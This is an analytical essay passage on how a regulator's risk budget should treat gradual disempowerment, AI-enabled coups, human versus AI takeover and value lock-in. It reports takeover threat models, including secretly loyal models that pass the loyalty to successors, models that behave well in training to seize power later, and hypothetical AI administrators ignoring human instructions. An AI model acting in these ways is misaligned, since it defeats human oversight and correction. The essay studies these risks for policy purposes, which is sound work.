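The researcher Matthew Barnett has defended this possibility. In an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he predicted that no single AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems with their own goals to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property. He thinks people could gain from living alongside them because trade can benefit both sides.

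The same month, commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he complained that "disempowerment" is vague. It can describe a world where humans receive less than 1% of income but have a high standard of living. He thinks people who warn of disempowerment should distinguish that world from worse ones.

Barnett set out the argument most fully in January 2025, in replies under Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argued that the Industrial Revolution reduced the aristocracy's power without necessarily making individual aristocrats worse off, and that most other people gained. Retired people live comfortably without working, on savings, investments and public support. Each of us is already helpless against the rest of society, yet few of us live in fear, because the law protects us. Barnett thinks the law could protect humans in the same way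 if AI systems had most of the power.

He would also give AI systems some control over the future on moral grounds, as parents do with children who don't share all their values. He expects these systems to be conscious and, having learned from human data, to share many human concepts, so he sees no impartial reason to rank their interests below ours. If he is right, AI rule could be an improvement from an impartial point of view.

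Barnett does not rest his case on wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he warned that human-level AI could push wages below what people need to live on. People would then have to live on property or public support, and how they fared would depend on whether their rights to these lasted.

Both sides could be right about the economics. Suppose humans begin with 90% of the world's capital and it grows by 5% a year, while capital owned by AI systems grows by 10%. After a century, humans would be more than 130 times richer but would have lost most of their economic power, because their share of capital would have fallen to about 8%. Their wealth would not protect them if AI systems bid up the prices of farmland and energy faster than that wealth grew.

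Both sides of the debate use the aristocracy as an example. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge uses it to show that owning most of the wealth at the start of a revolution does not preserve a class's position. Barnett can accept this because he is defending people's welfare, not their dominance. In a comment on the essay's LessWrong version, he adds that many aristocrats benefited from industry and some became industrialists. He suggests that people could similarly upload themselves to computers and join the AI systems.

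History does not show that a class without power is safe, so the comparison offers limited reassurance. British landowners lost power slowly, to people who ate the same food and lived under the same laws. Russian landowners lost theirs in 1917, and many were killed or went into exile.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a stronger argument in *Retiring Humans*. He says we have economic reasons, as well as empathy, not to rob retired people, because seizing one group's savings makes everyone else's less secure. But workers also have a personal interest in rules that protect the old, because they expect to grow old themselves. AI systems don't expect to become human, so they would have reason to respect human property only as long as robbing humans threatened property among AI systems, and they might learn to treat the two separately. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power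 Without an AI Takeover*, Duvenaud discusses how property rights could erode without a sudden seizure of power.

Barnett has shown that disempowerment need not be terrible, which is a reason not to give every case the same weight as extinction. But he has not shown that it would be safe, because the peaceful world he describes depends on laws that humans could no longer enforce. One reader of his replies asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have devised a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats.

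### Where does delegation become disempowerment?

People already delegate many decisions to experts. Central banks set interest rates, for example, and few voters could check the calculations. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) takes administrative law as a model because government agencies often know more than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and may drift from their original goals. Administrative law has rules on when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate, and which procedures keep the agency to those goals. Rule by experts is therefore not disempowerment as long as someone else can correct them.

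A hard case can help test which kinds of disempowerment should count. Suppose a country votes, by a large majority and after years of debate, to let AI administrators run its taxes, courts and defences. Sixty years later, its people live longer and better than anyone before them, own a third of the country's wealth and still hold elections. But the administrators ignore any instruction they consider harmful, and no human knows how to run the country without them.

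This looks like delegation by the test of consent, because the voters chose it, but they may not have understood what the administrators would become. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) traces political legitimacy to informed consent and argues that people can't commit themselves to something they don't understand. After sixty years, most people alive never voted on the arrangement. The test also works badly for the slow route, in which people freely agree to each step and nobody votes on the result.

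The share of resources left to humans is easier to measure and helps in judging how bad disempowerment is, but it does not show whether people have power. A child may own a fortune in a trust and have no say in how the trustees invest it. The human share in this country, a third, would probably satisfy any minimum a regulator chose, but the administrators could reduce it to a tenth next year and nobody could stop them.

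Asking whether people can reverse the arrangement gives a clearer answer. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The citizens in this example have none of these, so they are permanently disempowered, however well they live.

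This test should be whether people can take back the power to make decisions, not whether they can stop using a technology. We can't reverse our dependence on electricity or artificial fertiliser either, but neither makes decisions for us. *Human empowerment in an AI society* similarly treats trading some power for efficiency or reliability as harmless unless the trade comes with conditions such as dependency, manipulation or opacity.

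Reversal must also be possible in practice. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", the point beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that no institution could justify it. A country could pass this point while its constitution still allowed parliament to dismiss every AI administrator. Formal complaint procedures can make things worse when they give an institution legitimacy to delegate more but the complaints change nothing. A regulator could test whether reversal is still possible by holding regular drills, in which human officials overrule the AI administrators on something important and run a department without them for a month.

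A deliberate handover would then count whenever it was irrevocable, even if everyone alive endorsed it. This is stricter than the definition of extinction, which makes an exception for successors humans choose to become. People who become something else still control their own future, but appointing a permanent ruler gives up that control, including for their descendants. A handover that later generations could cancel would not count.

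### What slow routes add to a budget

Gradual disempowerment may not be complete until decades after a regulator issues a permit, so a risk budget needs to cover a period long enough to include it. Andrew Critch, a researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

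This is one person's very pessimistic forecast, but the delay in it matters. Suppose a regulator issued a permit in 2030 and counted only extinctions in the following ten years. On Critch's dates, almost none of the 40% would count, although humanity would already be on course for extinction by 2040. Extending the period to 2050 would cover the extinctions he forecasts, but not a loss of control that left people alive indefinitely. A better rule would count a loss of control once recovery stops being realistic, even if the full consequences arrive later.

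Nobody would see that point in a news report. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event, and concludes that much of its management must come later, as AI enters society. Pre-release tests can't show how millions of firms and officials will use a model over thirty years, so the measurements for the budget must continue after the permit is granted.

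Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that humans create, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes long-term studies and forecasting methods that might detect the loss of control in military systems before the worst effects occur. It also warns that people may cede authority before anyone notices the decline.

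These measures do not yet have limits. Kulveit and colleagues list where the tipping points lie as an open research question, and Kasirzadeh leaves the choice of critical thresholds to other work. A regulator could still set provisional limits and require a new permit every few years, granted only if officials could show that people were still able to take back the decisions they had delegated. The officials would need to judge this without relying on the AI systems under review, and they would need the power to enforce a refusal. Both become harder as disempowerment advances, so the early renewals matter most.

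Finally, a ban on superintelligence might not prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements in AI are enough to cause it, and a ban could still let ordinary AI take over offices, courts and armies. The baseline, meaning the risk under a ban, therefore includes some chance of permanent disempowerment. If that chance over fifty years were 10% under the ban and 25% with superintelligence permitted, permitting it would add 15 percentage points. A regulator who assumed the baseline was zero would attribute all 25 points to superintelligence, overstate what the ban achieves, and have no reason to monitor ordinary AI.

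## Does seizure of power by a small group count?

If a small group commanded AI systems that obeyed its every order, everyone else could be as powerless as they would be under AI rule. A safety regulator might not count this outcome against the risk limit because the technology would have worked as designed.

### Why a dictator might no longer need followers

Dictators have always had to keep some people content, such as officers and tax collectors, who can change sides if they think a rival would treat them better. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this limit by doing the work that a coup, and the government that follows it, now needs people to do.

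Leaders might make AI systems loyal to them personally. For example, a general who has trained his drones to obey him rather than the law could use them against parliament without having to persuade any soldiers to take part.

Someone might also give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the public while working for one person. Hundreds of people now help build a leading model, and any of them might notice tampering and report it. If AI systems take over that work, one person at the top could direct all of it. A secretly loyal system could then build the same loyalty into its successors, and governments and armies might adopt them without knowing about it.

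Finally, a few people might have sole access to the systems that are best at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. Davidson estimated in an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that the head of a leading AI project could secretly divert 1% of its computing power and get the equivalent of a million talented, hard-working people planning how to seize power.

Davidson also describes leaders who need no military force because they win an election and then remove the checks on their power. More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. Elected leaders have removed these checks in stronger democracies, such as Venezuela, which had been fairly healthy for forty years before Hugo Chávez came to power. Hadshar warned Qureshi in December 2025 that a small elite could also gain control of the world's political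 and economic decisions gradually, without a coup.

Work from 2026 says more about how such a regime would keep its power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) emphasises how much AI reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei writes that a powerful system could read a country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, though he admits that naming the last group is awkward for him as head of Anthropic.

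### Is an obedient system unsafe if a dictator owns it?

Suppose a superintelligence passes every test its engineers can devise. It follows instructions, reports its mistakes and shuts down on command. Its owner then orders it to overthrow the government, and it obeys. The system has worked as designed, so the fault seems to lie with the owner and the institutions that failed to stop him. On this view, a safety regulator should approve the system and leave the prevention of tyranny to constitutions, courts and treaties.

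There is also a practical argument for leaving seizures of power out of the limit. The chance of a coup depends on the character of a few people and the strength of the courts, which engineers have no special ability to judge. An honest regulator might have to publish an estimate of the chance that the president who appointed its director will use the system to stay in power. Few regulators would dare to do this, and one that did might be acting on behalf of the president's opponents.

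A permit to build superintelligence creates the means of seizing power, whatever the owner's intentions. Regulators ask who could steal plutonium before they license a plant that handles it, even though plutonium behaves as physicists predict. If a regulator knows that a permit would put an unbeatable army under one person's command, the chance that that person will use it is part of the risk of granting the permit. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* similarly argues that successful alignment research would give the operators of AI immense power, because they would need other people less and less.

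The Statement on Superintelligence requires that AI be built "controllably", which leaves open who controls it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats elections as a form of control, since voters can limit a government's actions by threatening to remove it. Governments can also limit voters, for example by restricting speech, and AI may help governments more than voters. An AI system that increases a government's control over its machines can therefore also reduce the public's control over the government.

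*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes a February 2026 dispute over who sets the limits on how an AI model is used. The US Department of Defense demanded the use of Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American firm to be given that designation. The limits were in a contract. Anthropic's constitution, a published document that sets out how Claude should behave, did not apply to military deployments. Testing whether Claude follows instructions would not have settled whose instructions it should follow.

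The line between technical and political faults is also less clear than the objection assumes. A secret loyalty is a hidden defect, and auditors can look for it as they would for any other. Developers can also train a model to refuse to help with a seizure of power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models for help in taking power from others. On average, the models refused 23.6% of these requests. They refused 13.8% when the loser would be an individual and 41.3% when it would be a whole society. Models were also somewhat more likely to refuse users who already had more power, though this was detectable only across all requests that shift power, including those in which nobody loses any.

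These requests ranged from office politics to government, specified no means, and went to models with reasoning switched off, so the results don't show that most models would assist a coup. But refusal rates for requests that shift power varied from 1% to 35% between models, so developers appear to have some control over how often their models refuse, and a regulator could test for refusal. Refusal protects the public mainly from ordinary users, since an owner who controls the training can remove it.

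Leaving out human seizures of power could also distort the estimate for AI takeover. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If forecasters assumed that every AI owner obeyed the law, they would miss takeovers that began this way.

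Misuse by the people in control therefore belongs in the budget. The drawback is that the regulator can no longer assess a model without considering who controls it. The same system might be acceptable if a legislature, a court and outside auditors could all inspect the orders it was given, but unacceptable if one person controlled it. The permit would have to specify who may command the system and lapse if that changed. If the government owns the project, someone outside that government would need to estimate the risk.

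### Would human rule be better than AI rule?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists global takeover, whether by AIs or by a group of humans, among the most catastrophic outcomes, and includes an illegitimate seizure of power by the company's own staff. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans toward the view that a human takeover would be worse. Many people would assume the opposite, because a human ruler would share at least some of our values.

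Davidson first compares ordinary humans with AI systems. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour. Developers can also monitor a system far more closely than society can monitor a person. He found the models of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

But an ordinary person would not seize the world. Davidson expects anyone who did to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. Such a ruler might hurt people out of sadism or revenge, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to. Davidson also thinks a human would be less competent than an AI, and more likely to make a disastrous mistake when dealing with threats or dangerous new technologies. He considers this very important, but concedes that a human who followed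 AI advice could do just as well. A dictator who owed his position to superhuman AI would have such advice, so the argument about competence works only if he ignored it.

Davidson's main reason on the other side is that we know much less about the values of future AI systems than about human values, so the worst AI systems could be far worse than the worst people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we score agents on how good their values are. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI scores follow one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and only agents scoring below −1 seize power. The average AI has better values than the average human, but among agents that seize power, the average score is about −1.5 for humans and about −2.8 for AIs.

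He then qualifies this argument. Whether an agent seizes power depends less on its long-term goals than on whether it respects laws and accepts correction. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept correction, but they might still have given it some decent goals. He worries more that later systems, if trained mostly on automated tasks that reward only success, may acquire goals of little value to anyone. He also thinks a dictator might become kinder once his power was secure, because he would have less to gain from mistreating people.

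Some commenters on LessWrong agreed with *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, but there were also several serious objections. One commenter pointed out that AI systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended, as when a system learned to identify rulers in medical images instead of tumours. Another commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour would earn it the chance to take over later. If so, we can infer little from the niceness of current models about the systems that could seize power.

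Another objection is that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause extinction than a takeover by a small group. Hardly any competent human wants everyone dead, and most of what people want, even just to be feared, requires other people. One commenter replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed collaborators, and the commenter thought that if Hitler could have replaced anyone he chose with machines, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

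Some readers thought we could recover more easily from human rule than from AI rule. A dictator can die or change his mind, and he may value other people for their own sake. Another reader answered that a dictator would ask his AI how to secure his power, and the advice might include how to avoid dying.

These last two objections matter less in a risk budget than in a general comparison. On the tree of end states, an AI takeover that kills everyone counts as extinction, so it should not also make AI rule look worse. A dictatorship that people could realistically overthrow isn't permanent, so it doesn't belong under rule by a few. That leaves the regulator to compare a permanent AI regime that keeps people alive with a permanent human one. Davidson's points about cruelty and revenge matter more in that comparison. The human regimes include one in which a dictator kills everyone except himself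 and a dozen friends, since humanity would not be extinct.

How the two regimes compare depends largely on how hard alignment is. One commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expected newer training methods to make it harder. Most of the danger comes from AI if alignment is hard, but if it is easy, AI takeover is also less likely, and seizures of power by humans make up a larger share of the remaining danger. A regulator who doesn't know how hard alignment is has no sound basis for ranking the two regimes firmly, and even less for giving human rule a weight of zero.

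80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* mentions a few reasons rule by a small group might be tolerable: AI might make everyone rich, a ruler who could not lose power would have no rational need to torture dissidents, and the winner might have taken power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race. 80,000 Hours does not find these very convincing. Even a kind ruler would leave nearly everyone without a say, and the ruler's moral blind spots could become permanent policy. Some dictatorships would still be far better than others, so the severity weight has to be an average over a wide range of outcomes.

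### How much power, and over how many people?

A loose definition of seizing power would include much of ordinary politics. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated the concentration of power together with the unfair distribution of benefits, and one cited the ten largest companies' share of the American stock market in support of the concern. This concern is a fair topic for a study of AI risks, but it can't be a reason to prohibit superintelligence indefinitely. Sienicki and Sienicki say that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe. An analyst also has to explain how the group's influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correcting it would fail.

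*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) proposes a stricter test. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. If "a majority of people" means most of humanity, the test gives these results for some invented cases.

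| Case | Does most of humanity lose its say? | Could anyone reverse it? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company has the only superintelligence for two years | No | Yes, through the state or its rivals | No |
| A president uses AI to become permanent dictator of a country of 50 million | No | Possibly, from abroad | No |
| A democracy dominates the world | Yes, outside its borders | Only its own voters | Unclear |
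| Several AI-run autocracies divide the world | Yes | No | Yes |
| One person rules the world permanently | Yes | No | Yes |

A temporary monopoly is mainly a warning sign. 80,000 Hours describes how the leading AI developer might outgrow the rest of the world, but outgrowing it would take time. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. It would need about 25 years to reach 99% of world output. A two-year lead is much less dangerous unless the leader uses it to disable its rivals, take over its government or build an army. The budget should therefore count the chance of those events rather than the monopoly.

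A democracy that dominates the world is harder to classify. Several hundred million voters are not a small group, but more than nine-tenths of humanity would live under a government they could not vote out. A coup in that country could also put the whole world under a dictatorship, with no foreign power strong enough to intervene. A regulator could count the chance that a small group later captures the dominant state, without counting the dominance itself as a bad outcome.

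The list should cover control over most of humanity, whether one small group holds it or several do. Amodei explains that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own.

Under a majority test, a dictatorship over 50 million people would not count against the risk limit, because they are less than 1% of humanity, even though the outcome would be terrible for them. Counting every national dictatorship in full would be too strict, since the risk of one in a single small country could then keep the ban in place for everyone. Giving less weight to dictatorships over smaller populations would avoid both problems.

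The budget should also count existing regimes that become permanent because of the permit. Almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours. If superintelligence made those governments impossible to remove, billions of people would lose their chance of freedom without anyone seizing new power, and a budget that counted only coups would miss this.

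A regulator could judge whether a concentration of power is permanent by examining how past regimes ended. Rulers die, their generals and ministers turn on them, workers strike, crowds revolt and foreign rivals defeat them. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could prevent most of these endings by replacing the ruling coalition, making human labour unnecessary and preserving a lead over rivals. A ruler's values might also outlive him if he built them into the machines. A concentration of power would count once none of these ways of ending it had a realistic chance of working. A law allowing the legislature to shut down the government's AI systems would provide another way, but only if the systems obeyed the legislature when the ruler told them not to.

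## Does value lock-in count, and where would the list then stop?

People other than dictators might also permanently determine the future. A legislature could entrust its laws to AI systems and tell them never to accept an amendment, and two governments could do the same with a treaty. Value lock-in includes all of these cases. Before counting lock-in against the risk limit, a regulator would want to know whether AI could make institutions last for centuries, and whether that would be bad.

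### How AI could make institutions last

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) attribute such instability in past governments to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove all these causes. An institution could then pursue almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

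The argument begins with how an institution could store its founders' values. Written laws record too little, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a scan of a founder's brain running as software or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. Keeping several copies protects the record. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of an error falls to about 0.03%, and with eleven copies it is below one in a billion. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also spread them around the world.

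A perfect record of the founders' values is useless if the AI police and judges stop caring about it. They would have to keep learning about the world, which might change what they want. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unused copy of the original mind whenever a hard case comes up. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The institution could also reset its working systems often and have fresh copies supervise experienced ones. If it still feared change, it could forbid philosophical inquiry that might cause it, or halt technological progress.

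Finally, the institution must have no rival that could overturn it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Like an AI-run dictatorship, it would not depend on human workers, and it could afford to have an AI watch every person. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour. Together, those chips probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, and computing has been getting cheaper for decades. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, which would not matter much to machines running on nuclear power. The remaining threats are alien civilisations, which we will probably not meet for billions of years, and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

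Some kinds of lock-in might not need a dominant power. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* considers what would happen if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely, and even after some trading, the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one.

In 2021 the writer Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and in *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it argues that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. It says that almost nobody might choose to build an institution they could not later change. It presents its arguments about storage and outside threats as solid, but its argument about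 the enforcers as less certain, because it cannot rule out every way in which an AI's values might drift. Leaving aliens aside, it says it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

Their argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that one institution becomes dominant, which they admit would be hard to achieve by agreement. The second is that someone learns to align AI systems reliably with a chosen goal. They think a simpler form of alignment would be enough, since the systems need only be about as capable as humans and a dominant institution could take its time inspecting them. If nobody manages even that, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge. Progress on alignment would therefore make AI rule less likely but deliberate lock-in easier, and a regulator who counted only AI rule would overlook the second effect.

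The evidence from history is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, so immortal rulers alone would apparently not be enough for lock-in.

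Lock-in need not last trillions of years to count against a risk budget. An unjust legal code that lasted 500 years would span about twenty generations, and an institution could preserve it that long with much less reliable machinery. It is unclear how likely this is. Forethought's essay predicts that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction and AI takeover. This is one philosopher's judgement, and it covers the securing of good outcomes as well as bad ones.

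### Terrible, flawed and good lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the future becomes locked in when people go from being notably uncertain about how it will turn out to facing a much smaller set of possibilities. Human extinction and a democracy that nobody can overthrow both fit this definition, which applies whether the result is good or bad. MacAskill points out that the definition doesn't sharply separate lock-in from other lasting effects of history.

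The clearest reason to count lock-in is that terrible values might become permanent, as slavery would have if machines had enforced the laws of 1800 ever since. The victims might not object. MacAskill thinks a post-AGI dictator would probably rule over people who sincerely supported him, because he could have them designed that way. A free society could also lock in its values by choosing the beliefs of its children and its AI systems. MacAskill cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing each new generation to agree with the last could end it.

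Other values would be merely flawed. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines a future in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. If P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K is the value of the future when we avoid one, the effect of creating the government is

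(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀),

where 0 marks the world without it and 1 the world with it. Setting K₀ at 100 gives 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4. The government saves one point by preventing extinction and loses five by making the future worse. A budget that counted only extinction would favour it anyway.

Some things might be good to make permanent, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. A ban on slavery therefore shouldn't count against a risk limit merely because it lasts.

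Even this ban could go wrong. Suppose its drafters define a slave as a human being owned by someone else, and digital minds later turn out to be conscious. The machines would keep enforcing a law that allows people to own such minds. The drafters could avoid this by making the principle permanent while letting later generations extend it to new kinds of being. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

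A regulator in 1800 might well have classed laws permitting slavery as good lock-in. This is a reason to judge lock-in partly by whether people can still correct it, not only by whether its values look right to those now in charge. Lock-in should go on the list when it entrenches seriously bad values or removes the means of discovering and correcting bad values.

### How much value could a good future lack?

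Once the budget counts the permanent lock-in of merely flawed values, it is hard to say how flawed they must be to count. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that the future could lose most of its possible value even if nobody is killed or oppressed, which makes that line much harder to draw.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a future many people would consider about as good as it could get could still contain an enormous moral mistake that its inhabitants never notice. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

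A civilisation could make the mistake of staying small. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what we could achieve by settling every galaxy within reach. A civilisation could also choose the wrong kind of good life. Future engineers might create minds that feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom. Refusing to build them might waste most of a civilisation's resources if only pleasure matters, but building nothing else would waste most of them if friendship and achievement matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option that every reasonable moral view would approve of.

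They illustrate the problem with a simple model. In it, a future has five independent features, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the future's value is the product of the scores. The average score for each feature is one half, but the average value is (½)⁵, or about 3%. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, whereas one better than 99.9% is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth even half that much.

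The model shows how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future, but its results depend on the number of features, which nobody knows. The review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of features, the average future could be worth about 10⁻²⁰ of the best. It also objects that the model leaves out futures of negative value, which we could easily produce.

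The mathematics also does not show that great futures are unlikely, because people might aim for one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by which gambles we should accept, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. If a happy world such as the common-sense utopia has lost most of its value, it is worth less than 0.5, and we should give it up for a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. This is a strong claim, and they admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes the opposite intuition, that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

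One could defend that intuition by claiming that value has an upper limit and that a common-sense utopia comes close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most versions of this view don't support the intuition. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that doubling it would nearly double the value we add. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, but good and bad things have separate limits, a tiny proportion of bad things could cancel much of the good. They find only a narrow group of views on which a mostly great future is easy to reach, all of which they consider implausible.

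A government doesn't have to settle this dispute. It can refuse to risk its citizens' lives for the sake of distant galaxies even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about value. It also doesn't have to regard an imperfect future as empty, and a reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one as barren or neutral.

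Suppose a risk budget counts every shortfall from the best attainable future and limits the expected loss to 1%, where extinction counts as a loss of 100%. A 50% chance of a future 10% worse than the best attainable gives an expected loss of 0.5 × 10% = 5%. That is five times the limit, even if the project had no chance of killing or oppressing anyone.

The figures in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) would make the excess far larger. For illustration, he assumes an 80% chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and a surviving future worth 10% of the best. Removing the danger of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. MacAskill uses these figures to discuss where people should direct their efforts, not to design a risk limit, and he says improving good futures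 may be harder than preventing catastrophes.

The calculation would not work as a risk limit. The expected value of the future on his figures is 80% × 10%, or 8% of the best possible, so the expected loss is 92% and no project could pass. A permanent ban on superintelligence would probably fail too, because a world without the technology would also fall far short of the best. If it did, the limit could not help anyone choose between a project and a ban.

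### Three ways to stop the list

A regulator could require a minimum loss, count only losses that nobody can reverse, or leave missed improvements out. These tests disagree about some invented cases:

| Case | Loss of at least 50%? | Irreversible? | More than a missed improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines enforce a slave code forever | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A permanent world government makes the future 5% worse | No | Yes | Yes |
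| A free, rich society falls far short of the best but can still change | Depends on the starting point | No | No |
| Machines enforce a well-drafted ban on slavery forever | No | Yes | No |

Greaves's α is the smallest fraction of value that must be lost for an outcome to count as a catastrophe. With α at 50%, neither the world government nor a future 10% below the best would count. That result depends on measuring the loss from the expected value of the future, as Greaves does. If a regulator measured from the best attainable future instead, a common-sense utopia could lose more than half the possible value and count as a catastrophe.

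A high cut-off might miss few important lock-ins. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, so they would already count as existential catastrophes. The commenter allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

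Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose governments make ten permanent decisions, on matters such as the legal status of digital minds and the ownership of other planets, and each removes 7% of the future's remaining value. Each loss is far below the 50% cut-off, but together they leave about 48% of the original value (0.93¹⁰). A regulator that counts only losses above a minimum would have to apply that minimum to such decisions as a group.

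A test of reversibility does not require knowing what the best future looks like. The free, rich society passes because its people can still discover their mistakes and correct them. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a similar condition, in which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He would rather aim for this than for any particular ideal.

Used alone, however, the test would count the ban on slavery, as well as trivial things such as a calendar that nobody could ever change. It can also miss what MacAskill regards as a central case of lock-in, in which powerful people may be able to change a society but never do so. Citizens designed to love their government might have the right to vote it out but never want to. The regulator would need to ask whether people could still come to question the arrangement, as well as whether the law would let them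 change it.

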